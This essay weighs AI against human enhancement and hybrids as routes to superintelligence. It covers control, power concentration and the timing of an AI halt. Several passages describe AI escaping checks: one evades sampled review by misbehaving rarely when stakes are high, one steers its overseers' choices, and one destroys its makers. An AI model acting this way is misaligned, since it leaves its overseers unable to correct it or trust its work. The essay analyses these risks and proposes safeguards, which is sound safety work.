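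An AI that rewrites itself is harder still to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though it may take impossibly long. The paper proves that no general method can tell in advance, for every self-modifying system, whether it will stay safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita adds that this doesn't mean such systems are unsafe. Developers could still prove that a particular change was safe, or forbid any change they couldn't check.

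The containment theorem applies equally to an enhanced person with a computer. Alfonseca and colleagues support their assumption about superintelligence by quoting Turing, who wrote that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and eraser is "in effect a universal machine". Such a person could run any program and decide to cause harm if it stopped. An ordinary person with a laptop could do the same, and nobody concludes from this that people can't live together safely. Because a human life is finite, whether a person will cause harm is answerable in principle, but the same is true of an AI on finite hardware. In practice the AI is easier to check, because its developers at least have its code.

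The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either route. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that we already use billions of programs without proof that they are safe. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, and the same caution makes sense for a person with comparable power.

### Who holds the power

The most serious control failure on the augmentation route would probably be a small group gaining lasting power over everyone else. Even kind and sane enhanced people could cause this if only some families, or only one government, had access to the technology.

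Unequal access would have its largest effect at the top of the IQ range. Suppose one child in 400 gained 60 IQ points through genetic enhancement, which might be possible with many rounds of embryo selection, and that the enhanced children's scores varied as much as other people's. They would make up about 60% of their generation's members with IQs above 145 and about 97% of those above 160. People with IQs this high are the most likely to run laboratories, banks and ministries, although intelligence isn't the same as power. The enhanced people could also afford to enhance their own children, and might vote against paying to enhance anyone else's.

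A government could make the problem worse by selecting for obedience. Genetic scores predict personality too poorly for this to achieve much soon, and schools and propaganda would probably have a larger effect. It would be easier to offer enhancement only to loyal adults. An implant that could alter its user's motives would give a government more direct control. Emulation would too, because a ruler could copy one obedient official thousands of times.

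Obedience is dangerous because governments need people to carry out their orders, and those people can check a government by refusing. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. A security service selected for obedience would be less likely to refuse such an order.

An AI that obeyed every order would remove this protection. Its commander wouldn't have to persuade soldiers or officials, and would depend less on the public for work and taxes. Bostrom warned that even an AI that only answered questions, and worked exactly as intended, could give its operator enormous power. Making an AI obey its creators can therefore make everyone else less safe. Whoever commanded such an AI could also gain power much faster than an enhanced elite, whose members would take decades to grow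 up and might quarrel.

Power that comes from AI would be easier to take away than power that comes from human enhancement, at least early on. An AI depends on data centers, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so a court or a foreign government could find them and have them shut down. A company could withdraw access from a customer who abused its AI. Nobody can decently take back an enhancement from a person, and genetic enhancements can pass to that person's children.

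Safeguards against misuse by whoever commands an AI can operate while the AI is in use. Important actions could require approval from several people who answer to different institutions, and developers could train the AI to refuse plainly illegal orders from anyone, including themselves. With genetic enhancement, the most important safeguards have to be in place before the children are born. Governments could make enhancement available to every family on the same terms, let parents choose traits within legal limits, and forbid armies and security services from running their own programs. Enhanced adults would have the same rights and duties as everyone else, and the boards supervising their most sensitive work could include unenhanced people.

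## Checking for mixed human and AI systems that the comparison leaves out

Bostrom's five routes to superintelligence leave out hybrid systems, in which people and AI think together. Some writers see this omission as part of a larger mistake, in which the debate about superintelligence focuses so heavily on machines that it overlooks what people could become by changing their biology or teaming up with AI. This criticism is mostly wrong about Bostrom's coverage of the routes, but it is fair when applied to funding and to work on control.

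### The charge of neglect

The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, applies Good's idea of runaway self-improvement to human biology. Adults would edit the genes in their own brains with help from "narrow" AI, meaning software that is good at one kind of task. They would simulate a genetic change on a computer, adjust and retest it, then make the edit. Each edit would make them slightly smarter and so better at designing the next one. Pearce expects humanity's future to be "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

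Pearce's example suggests how complicated this would be. Mice with extra copies of the gene for a receptor called NR2B learn faster, but they also seem to feel more pain. A person who copied the change might also add a pain-dulling variant of another gene, which could have its own side effects. Pearce relies on software to track these effects. But as the interactions multiply, people would leave more of the design to the software, so even this biological proposal becomes a hybrid. It would also be slow, since Pearce expects sophisticated self-editing later this century.

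The delay matters less if machines can't reach superintelligence first, and Pearce doubted that they could. Pearce argued that digital computers are not conscious, and that an unconscious machine would understand neither other minds nor its own, but acknowledged that the theory of consciousness behind this is not a mainstream view. Nobody has settled whether today's AI models are conscious, but they are already good at things Pearce expected to be very hard for an unconscious machine, such as working out what people mean.

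The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a different kind of merger in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought people would gradually add artificial parts to their brains until most of their thinking was nonbiological, and he expected a profound transformation in human abilities in 2045. He also expected the resulting intelligence to reflect human values because it would grow up inside human society. A later chapter, *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020), sorts the possible futures into co-evolution, fusion and replacement. Kurzweil predicted fusion, while Bostrom mostly worries about replacement.

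*Biological superintelligence*, a forum post from the 2020s, makes the most direct complaint of neglect, calling the approach "underrated and relatively neglected". It defines biological superintelligence as any superhuman intelligence organized much like a human brain, and its examples include brain emulations, implants, genetically engineered "superbrains" and neuromorphic AI. The post argues that such minds would avoid the alignment and control problems entirely if they arrived before artificial general intelligence.

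That claim is too strong. The list includes neuromorphic AI, which wouldn't inherit anyone's motives, and even a mind that starts with human motives may lose them as it changes. One commenter on the post also pointed out that the condition about timing is hard to meet.

### How much space Bostrom gave to people

The paperback of *Superintelligence* discusses augmentation at length. Its chapter on paths to superintelligence has about 11 pages on biological cognition (43–54), more than on any other route. It has about eight each on AI and whole brain emulation, four on brain-computer interfaces, and three on networks and organizations. A later chapter has another five pages on how cognitive enhancement would affect the transition.

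Bostrom's chapters on control spend more than 90 pages on the control problem, the kinds of AI people might build, and how to choose their values and instill them. Only about two of those pages discuss augmentation as a way to get good motives. Another page covers adjusting an emulation's motives, and about six cover "institution design", organizing a group of minds, such as emulations, so that they keep one another in check. No section covers how to control a person and an AI that work as a unit.

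Bostrom's reason for this was that machines would eventually outclass anything biological. One early reader was still surprised that his book dismissed brain interfaces so quickly, because a hybrid ought to combine the best features of its parts. The reader argued that a competent chess player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers, but that claim was a few years out of date.

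### Money and research

Enhancing people attracts very little money compared with AI. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, Merge Labs launched with about $250 million, and Preventive, a startup that studies embryo editing, raised about $30 million. Together that is less than a thousandth of a year's spending on data centers. Even that overstates spending on enhancement, since these companies will spend the money over several years and much of it will go to treating or preventing disease. The low spending supports the forum post's complaint, though it doesn't prove that enhancement deserves more.

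Nearly every company that sells AI wants people to work with it, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people and AI perform together. But few of these experiments test whether the people still add anything. A large 2026 review collected 1,955 measurements of people working with AI, and only 171 of them, about 9%, came with a test of the AI working alone. A company can find out whether AI helps its staff without that test, but the test is needed to know whether human-AI hybrids are a separate route to superintelligence.

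### Firms and networks with AI inside

Hybrids fit most naturally into Bostrom's fifth route, networks and organizations. A company can already design a passenger jet that no employee fully understands by dividing the work among specialists, giving them reasons to cooperate, and following procedures for combining and checking their work. AI could improve each of these steps by doing some of the specialists' work, finding the colleague who knows the answer, or noticing that two departments are relying on incompatible assumptions. With enough such improvements, the organization would become a collective superintelligence.

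AI companies are probably the closest thing today to a mixed human and AI system, because their staff use AI to build better AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before therefore partly measures how fast people and AI make progress together.

An organization that would do just as well without its people is really a pure AI system, even if it is called a "hybrid". *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes "human augmentation", where people do better with AI than without it, from "human-AI synergy", where the combination does better than either people or AI alone. Hybrids can have a higher ceiling than pure AI only if there is synergy.

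### The rise and decline of chess teams

Chess provided the most famous example of synergy. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005–2008, in which teams of humans and machines, known as centaurs, did better than the best humans and the best machines alone. Two amateurs with several ordinary computers won the first tournament. They were weaker players than the grandmasters they beat but better at managing their programs.

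Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human's main job was usually to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed, until the programs became so strong that this stopped helping. Choosing between them has since become useful again because the best programs now work on quite different principles, but a program makes the choice.

An experiment in *Modeling the Centaur* helps explain why people lost that job. It paired Leela, a very strong chess program, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. In principle, the team could gain a lot by letting Maia choose the move in the right positions. A chess expert could identify only a small part of those opportunities, and a network trained by trial and error, without any chess expertise, found more of them. So even a much weaker partner can contribute, but people may not be the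 best judges of when to use it.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against treating this history as simply a failure. As engines improved, a team's results depended less on skill at chess and more on skill at choosing, tuning and managing engines, so on this view the human contribution changed instead of disappearing. That is a fair description of the 2000s, but the later history suggests that machines can take over these tasks too.

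### What people add to strong models

Chess might be a special case, so broader evidence matters more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

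When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI alone (g = –0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another with the same design, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got only 55% right alone and 69% with its help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

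*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments came before today's leading language models and mostly tested simpler systems that sort things into categories. The same three researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review that covers only generative AI and updates itself. Its October 2026 run drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = –0.35). The second figure looks worse than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some individual entries may be wrong, though the overall pattern matches the earlier review.

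Newer experiments show how much potential value human-AI combinations are missing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini the same questions on subjects such as science, factual accuracy and deception. A program then chose the human or the AI answer to each question based on how confident each side was. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested 416 people on tasks that resemble supervising an AI, such as spotting unsafe plans, and gave some of them AI help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources.

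| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, with Anthropic's Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | 78.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, with Google's Gemini | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 94.0% |

The last column shows the share of questions that the unaided people, the AI or both answered correctly, which is the score a perfect judge would get by always picking the right answer when either gave it. (Chanda and colleagues don't report this share or the AI's score on the doctors' questions, but both can be calculated from their counts.) In every row the perfect judge beats the AI by at least six points, while the real combinations range from about five points worse than the AI to one point better.

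It is hard to know when to believe the human and when to believe the AI. GPT-5-mini was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for choosing between human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each setup, the results were on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source.

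The possible gain also shrinks as AI improves, because people can add correct answers only where the AI is wrong. On one set of factual questions GPT-5-mini already scored 98.3%, so even perfect human help could have added only 1.7 points, and Xu and colleagues left that set out of their combined tests. Shi and colleagues found that people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, but they likewise chose tasks on which AI scored below 70% in screening, so that share is probably higher than it would be in everyday work.

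Some recent results are more favorable to hybrids. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model and a standard planning algorithm did about 10% better than the best result without a human-AI team. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions it couldn't solve, so they were doing more than copying its answers. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than today's best models, so this may be another case of synergy with an AI close to the human level.

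A study of doctors used a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) later extended *First, do NOHARM* with a randomized trial in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. Those with access to the model wrote better plans than those without AI, but still scored below leading models alone. Many barely used the AI, and those who did often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all its useful suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the AI's plans and their originals. People can evidently still improve on the AI's work here, though they lose much of the benefit by ignoring good advice.

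How a team divides its work may matter more than how talented its members are. In the 2026 review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this by having GPT-5-mini split hard questions into parts and pass people the parts where its confidence was low. This helped people with long documents and fact-finding but did not help them spot deception, perhaps because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was lying.

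### Who controls a hybrid

The AI in a hybrid is meant to find ways to achieve the person's goals, but in practice it also influences those goals, because the person usually chooses among options that the AI has found and described. A manager who asks for ways to save money and receives five plans, all involving layoffs, may never consider a plan without them. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if the AI has learned that managers tend to approve such plans.

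A closer connection makes the influence harder to notice. One commenter on *Biological superintelligence* called this the "Dr. Octopus" problem, after the scientist in *Spider-Man 2* whose AI-controlled mechanical arms take control of him. The self-editing Pearce describes would carry a similar risk, because people would use software to redesign their own moods and motives. Pearce hopes they would choose to become kinder, for instance by giving themselves strong mirror-touch synaesthesia, which makes people feel pain when they see someone else hurt. But once an edit had changed someone's motives, those new motives would guide the next edit. Pearce also expects such people to reject outside limits on editing their own genomes, so nobody else could reliably stop them.

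#### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval protects people only if the reviewer would refuse when the AI is wrong. An organization should therefore measure how many of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch, because reviewers can miss most of those mistakes and still have high overall accuracy.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, but people who could see a few possible answers from the AI, with reasons, were right only 20.6% of the time. With the AI's help, people did better on questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but there was a similar drop with Gemini and a different kind of help.

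Evidence that looks convincing can make the problem worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors sometimes started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. They kept the right answer 92% of the time when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but only 34.8% of the time when a source did. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from just 23 decisions, but the drop is large. A more capable AI would presumably be better at finding sources that look convincing, whether or not it was right.

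An organization can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in the work they review. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A hospital or an AI company could do the same, and stop counting its reviewers' approval as a safeguard if they caught too few of the planted errors. Reviewers would also stay more independent if they recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's, which Shi and colleagues suggest testing.

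#### When only one partner improves

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 90 of AI work and 10 of human review. If the AI's speed doubles every four months, its part takes about 11 hours after one year and 1.4 hours after two. The review still takes 10 hours, so by then it accounts for nearly 90% of the total time. A competitor that skipped the review could finish eight times as fast.

The team will therefore be under pressure to review less, and may do so without deciding to hand control to the AI. It could check every second result, then only those the AI marks as doubtful, then only a summary the AI writes. Wu and colleagues expect medicine to move from reviewing every recommendation to auditing AI systems from a distance, because case-by-case review is "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable". Sampling can work well for common mistakes, but it is a weak defense against an AI that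 misbehaves rarely and only when the stakes are high. AI developers still expect doctors to take responsibility for every answer they use, so a doctor may be blamed for decisions the AI has effectively made.

Upgrading the people would restore the balance only briefly. A hybrid whose AI keeps improving thus tends to become a pure AI. Kurzweil's merger would probably do the same, because he expected the nonbiological part to become far more powerful than the biological one. The change may be hard to see from outside, because the same people still hold the same jobs. Regulators could check for it by regularly testing the AI without its human partners. If the AI did as well alone as with them, the safeguards for pure AI should apply to it.

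### Judgment about ends

Defenders of hybrids can accept all this and still argue that people should stay involved. Most of the experiments have a correct answer, and chess has a fixed goal, so they test only whether people are good at finding ways to reach a set goal. They can't show who should decide what goals a society should have. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that judging whether a model is doing what people intended needs human input, especially in unfamiliar situations where the AI can't reliably tell what people want.

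Being able to predict a person's choice doesn't give an AI the right to make it. This answers the objection that AI may soon predict people's wishes better than they can express them. A future model might, for example, predict how someone would vote after a year of careful thought. But an adult may refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows more about the likely result, and a democracy counts the votes of people who know little about economics. These rights don't depend on being more intelligent than everyone else, so a more intelligent machine wouldn't remove them.

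A more serious difficulty is that ends and means are hard to separate. Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce traffic deaths, and the AI proposes a plan that would save 50 lives a year but slowly ruin two neighborhoods. Whether that is acceptable is a question about values that the residents should answer, but they can do so only if somebody tells them about the neighborhoods. As plans become more complicated, people need more help to understand what they are choosing, and if the AI that made the plan provides that help, it can influence their choice.

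The defenders' reply therefore gives a good reason to keep people in charge, but not a reason to think hybrids are a more powerful route than pure AI. The people in such a system are its principals, the ones it is supposed to serve, and they may add nothing to its intelligence. They still need an independent source of information. A second AI from another developer could examine each plan and explain its downsides and whom it would hurt. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than a single company's model reviewing its own work. But the second AI can miss the same problems as the first. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with people's, so it would be unwise to leave all the checking to machines.

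## Deciding which route should come first

No government or funder can simply pick the route to superintelligence, but money and regulation can change the order in which technologies arrive. In *The strategic picture*, chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes the principle of "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that make an existential catastrophe less likely and slowing down those that make one more likely. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

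Even if people eventually develop every possible technology, it matters who develops each one, when, and what else they have learned by then. Scientists often say that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it, but Bostrom notes that they rarely use the same argument to call extra government funding futile.

### Would smarter people bring AI too soon?

Bostrom favors enhancing people first even though it would bring AI sooner and leave less time to solve the control problem. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk.

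A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, as when a soldier keeps his head above the parapet. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and hurrying doesn't reduce it much, just as running twice as fast across a minefield doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks a sudden arrival of superintelligence would be a step risk. If so, the date would matter less than how well people had prepared.

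If enhancement sped up all research equally, people would be no better or worse prepared for superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away and enhancement doubles the pace of all research. Superintelligence would arrive in 10 years, but researchers would still have done 20 years' worth of work on control. If enhancement tripled the pace of control research and only doubled the pace of AI research, they would have done 30 years' worth by then.

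Bostrom expects smarter people to help control research more than AI development. AI developers can learn a lot by trial and error, but nobody can safely practice on a superintelligence, so control research depends more on foresight and abstract reasoning. Smarter people are also more likely to see that the control problem exists. If they were in charge when superintelligence arrived, they would be better at applying whatever solutions they had and improvising the rest.

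For some dangers, though, calendar time matters more than intelligence. Bostrom imagines a future weapon after which every war would have a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Countries might need generations to learn to live in peace, and smarter inventors would only bring the weapon sooner.

The control problem now looks like a mixture of the two. Much of today's safety research is experimental. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, tested on real models which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Trial and error therefore helps control research more than Bostrom expected, which weakens his argument. But those experiments use models that people can still correct, so they may not show how a system that nobody can correct would behave.

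The problem is also partly political. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that designing treaties, policies and professional rules is hard intellectual work that smarter people would do better. That is plausible for writing a treaty, but less so for getting rival governments to trust each other, which may take years however clever the diplomats are.

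Timing is a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument, because genetically enhanced children would probably grow up too late to affect how AI develops. But he says most of his reasoning also applies to other ways of making people think better, which would include the AI tools researchers use now. By his test, a tool that helps safety researchers more than it helps other AI researchers is worth having even if it brings superintelligence closer, but one that mainly speeds up the training of more powerful models is not.

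### Should anyone promote emulation?

Technology coupling makes it harder to choose an order, because funding one technology may also produce another that is a necessary step toward it or an obvious thing to build next. Pursuing brain emulation, for example, may lead to neuromorphic AI before emulation is achieved and to AI built from scratch afterward.

Supporters hope that emulations would be easier to understand than AI, have human motives and lead to a more gradual rise to superintelligence (a slower takeoff). Bostrom is only partly convinced. We know what human minds can do, but not how a digitized one would respond to upgrades, and careful engineers might build an AI whose changes were easier to predict. Even a person chosen for exceptional virtue might behave badly when offered control of the world. A slower takeoff would give people more time to react but also make it more likely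 that several rival groups ended up with comparable power, which Bostrom doubts is desirable.

*Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's guide to this part of the chapter, questions whether the takeoff would be slower, since progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. For example, a nearly finished emulation might do nothing useful until researchers fix the last serious error. They would then suddenly have a capable worker they could copy.

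The best argument for emulation, which Eth also makes, is that emulations could help make later AI safe. Bostrom imagines a project six months ahead of its rivals that runs patient, safety-minded emulations at 100,000 times human speed. They would have 50,000 years of their own time to work on the control problem before any competitor caught up. Current hardware would allow only five times human speed, which would give each emulation two and a half years, though many copies could divide the work. The benefit therefore depends on very fast computers, which would also make the emulations much harder for ordinary people to supervise.

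Whatever the emulations achieved, AI would still come later, because Bostrom expects mature AI to be the more powerful technology. Going straight to AI involves one dangerous transition, while emulation first involves two. If p₁ is the risk of catastrophe in the first transition and p₂ is the risk in the second for a world that survives the first, then:

total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

The figures in this table are invented to show how the choice works.

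| Plan | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to AI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Emulation first, then AI | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Push for emulation, with a 30% chance of getting neuromorphic AI first | 0.70 × 0.28 + 0.30 × 0.40 | 0.316 |

In this example, emulation carries a risk of 0.10, and the emulations' help lowers the risk from AI from 0.30 to 0.20. The total risk of pursuing emulation first is therefore 0.28, slightly lower than the 0.30 risk of going straight to AI. But a funder can only pay for research that might lead to an emulation. If that research has a 30% chance of producing neuromorphic AI first, at a risk of 0.40, the total rises to 0.316 and going straight to AI is safer.

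Emulation first stops being the safer choice once the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first exceeds one in six. Even if that chance were zero, emulation first would be safer only if it lowered the later risk from AI to below about 0.22. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to rely on such small differences.

The calculation also leaves out the most likely result today, that AI built from scratch arrives first whatever the funder does. Bostrom points out that speeding up emulation changes the order only if the two technologies would otherwise arrive close together, with AI slightly ahead. If there were a 95% chance that speeding up emulation made no difference to the order, doing so would change the total risk by about a tenth of a percentage point or less, whether or not neuromorphic AI was a danger.

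Promoting emulation therefore makes most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, is not very worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The last condition doesn't hold in 2026, although a long halt to AI development could change that.

A funder who wanted to support emulation anyway could pay for brain scanning instead of computer models of how brain circuits work. Bostrom thought this would give AI designers less to borrow. Cheaper scanning would let researchers scan many different people at the start, so the first emulations would be less likely to be millions of copies of a few individuals. If researchers had plenty of scans but too few computers to run them, the takeoff would probably be slower.

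### Building a 747 or enlarging a bird

Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people who hoped to upgrade human minds before anyone built AI had overlooked which technology was easier. He compared building AI to building a Boeing 747, and upgrading a human mind to enlarging a living bird until it was as big as the plane. The bird has the advantage that it can already fly, but nobody could enlarge it that much without understanding flight, and anyone who understood flight that well could build the plane. He concluded that it would be easier to build AI first and then have it upgrade human minds.

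The argument is clearest for emulation. Yudkowsky expected that any technology able to scan a whole brain in enough detail would also provide far more computing power than AI needed. By then, researchers would have spent years studying detailed pictures of working brain circuits. To make the emulation smarter, they would also have to know how the brain's main functions contribute to intelligence. He thought someone could build an AI with only part of this knowledge and equipment. This is an argument from technology coupling, although Yudkowsky didn't use the term.

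He thought smaller enhancements might arrive sooner but achieve too little. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would not give humanity any new ability, because many people are already that clever. To achieve enough, an enhancement would have to produce someone smarter than the smartest people today, and that person would still need years to learn a field. He also feared that regulators would not approve the experiments.

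Yudkowsky therefore chose to work on making AI safe. This work would do no harm if AI turned out to be harder than enhancement, whereas waiting for enhanced people could be fatal if AI was easier. But he wasn't certain, and said he might change jobs if somebody found an enhancement technique that was safer, easier and powerful enough to matter.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares considered enhancing human intelligence the most promising thing to do after shutting down AI development. They still didn't expect enhanced people to win a race against AI, so Yudkowsky's view of the order had hardly changed. His expectations of AI had changed more. In 2008 he hoped that designers could build safety into an AI from the beginning, with "orders of magnitude of safety margin". In 2025 he and Soares described companies trying to grow "inscrutable superintelligences" that their makers don't understand.

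The 747 comparison left out the possibility that developers would build something like the plane without first understanding flight, as they have now done. Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would come before radical enhancement seems right so far. But he preferred that order because he thought people could design an AI carefully, and that reason now looks much weaker.

He also changed his mind about stopping AI, or at least about relying on it. The 2008 chapter said that giving up a dangerous technology usually requires everyone to cooperate, which it called impossible. The 2025 plan depends on governments stopping everyone. The two positions are consistent if the alternative to stopping AI is almost certain extinction, but the plan now has to succeed politically before the biology matters.

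### Halting AI to enhance researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their plan for enhanced researchers can run alongside AI development. *Why would making humans smarter help?* accepts that AI weaker than humans might speed up the biotechnology, but argues that even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't build a safe superintelligence within six years while the rest of the industry raced to build an unsafe one. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend investing in other alternatives to AI, and say that people who oppose enhancement can still support the halt to AI development.

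In Bostrom's model of an AI race, several teams compete, and each decides how much effort to put into safety instead of speed. If the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so every team ends up taking none. Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous. However, a team that is much more capable than its rivals can take some precautions and still win. A group of enhanced researchers might have such a lead, but only if they were working before the race ended.

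The plan therefore succeeds only if the halt lasts. Strong genetic enhancement would probably take about 40 years to produce a large group of adult researchers. If a halt has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting 40 years is (1 − p)^40.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 82% | 67% |
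| 0.25% | 95% | 90% |

A 5% yearly risk of the halt failing would probably ruin the plan, though a politician thinking about the next election might find it tolerable. Even at 1%, the halt would fail about a third of the time over 40 years. If enhanced researchers then had a 70% chance of solving alignment, the plan would succeed only about 47% of the time (0.67 × 0.70). A method that took 20 years instead of 40 would help a great deal, especially if the halt was fragile.

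The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant. Inspectors might get better at finding secret projects, and governments might get used to the rules. But if chips and algorithms kept improving, a secret project would become cheaper every year. The first group to break the rules could also have far more computing power than it needed, which Bostrom calls a "hardware overhang", so its AI might improve very quickly. A long halt would therefore have to cover chips and research on algorithms as well as the training of large models, which is the kind of ban Yudkowsky and Soares want. If the halt collapsed after 30 years, some of the safety research done by then would still be useful, but people could have less time to use it.

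The pacing proposals of late 2026 would slow AI until safeguards caught up, but they would not halt it for 40 years. In November, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

#### The cost of waiting

A long halt would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 2.5 billion over 40 years. A successful superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

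Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages slightly more than 40 years. If success added only 20 years of life, that limit would fall to 33%.

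When Bostrom assumes that risk falls over time as safety research advances, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases, the best course in the model is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Raising a generation of enhanced researchers would require a much longer halt than most of these results support.

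However, the model counts only the interests of people who already exist. Including future generations would give a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all their lives. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider important factors that the paper leaves out. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

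Even for people alive today, a 40-year halt could be worthwhile if AI is dangerous enough. Suppose half of them would still be alive when it ended. If superintelligence had a 5% chance of going well now and a 60% chance after the halt, waiting would raise an average person's chance of living to benefit from 5% now to 30%. If superintelligence instead had an 80% chance of going well now and a 95% chance after the halt, waiting would lower that person's chance from 80% to about 48%. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and supporters of a halt is therefore about how dangerous AI is now and how much safer people could make it.

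Other disasters could happen during the halt. In 2014 Bostrom thought this risk was low enough that a ten-year delay would do little harm. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, based on the "Great Filter". We see no sign of alien civilizations, so something may stop nearly all of them from spreading through space. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would be as visible as they would have been, so the danger to fear may be something other than AI. A reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilization without colonizing the universe. The Great Filter argument is too speculative a basis for deciding how long a halt should last, but a 0.1% annual risk of another disaster adds up to about 4% over 40 years.

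### Other orders of development

The reversal test gives a general reason to expect more intelligence to help. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would also reduce the danger from AI in several specific ways, even if enhanced people never solved alignment. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases and making everyone richer, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. Smarter AI developers might also see the danger more clearly. And warnings about AI would be harder to dismiss if most of them came from people who were obviously cleverer and better informed than its developers.

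Benson-Tilsen also argues that doing great good usually requires more understanding than doing great harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. AI developers can keep trying until they build something powerful, but may have only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. If so, extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps the race. This is close to Bostrom's argument about foresight, and it has the same weakness if much of the safety work can be done by experiment.

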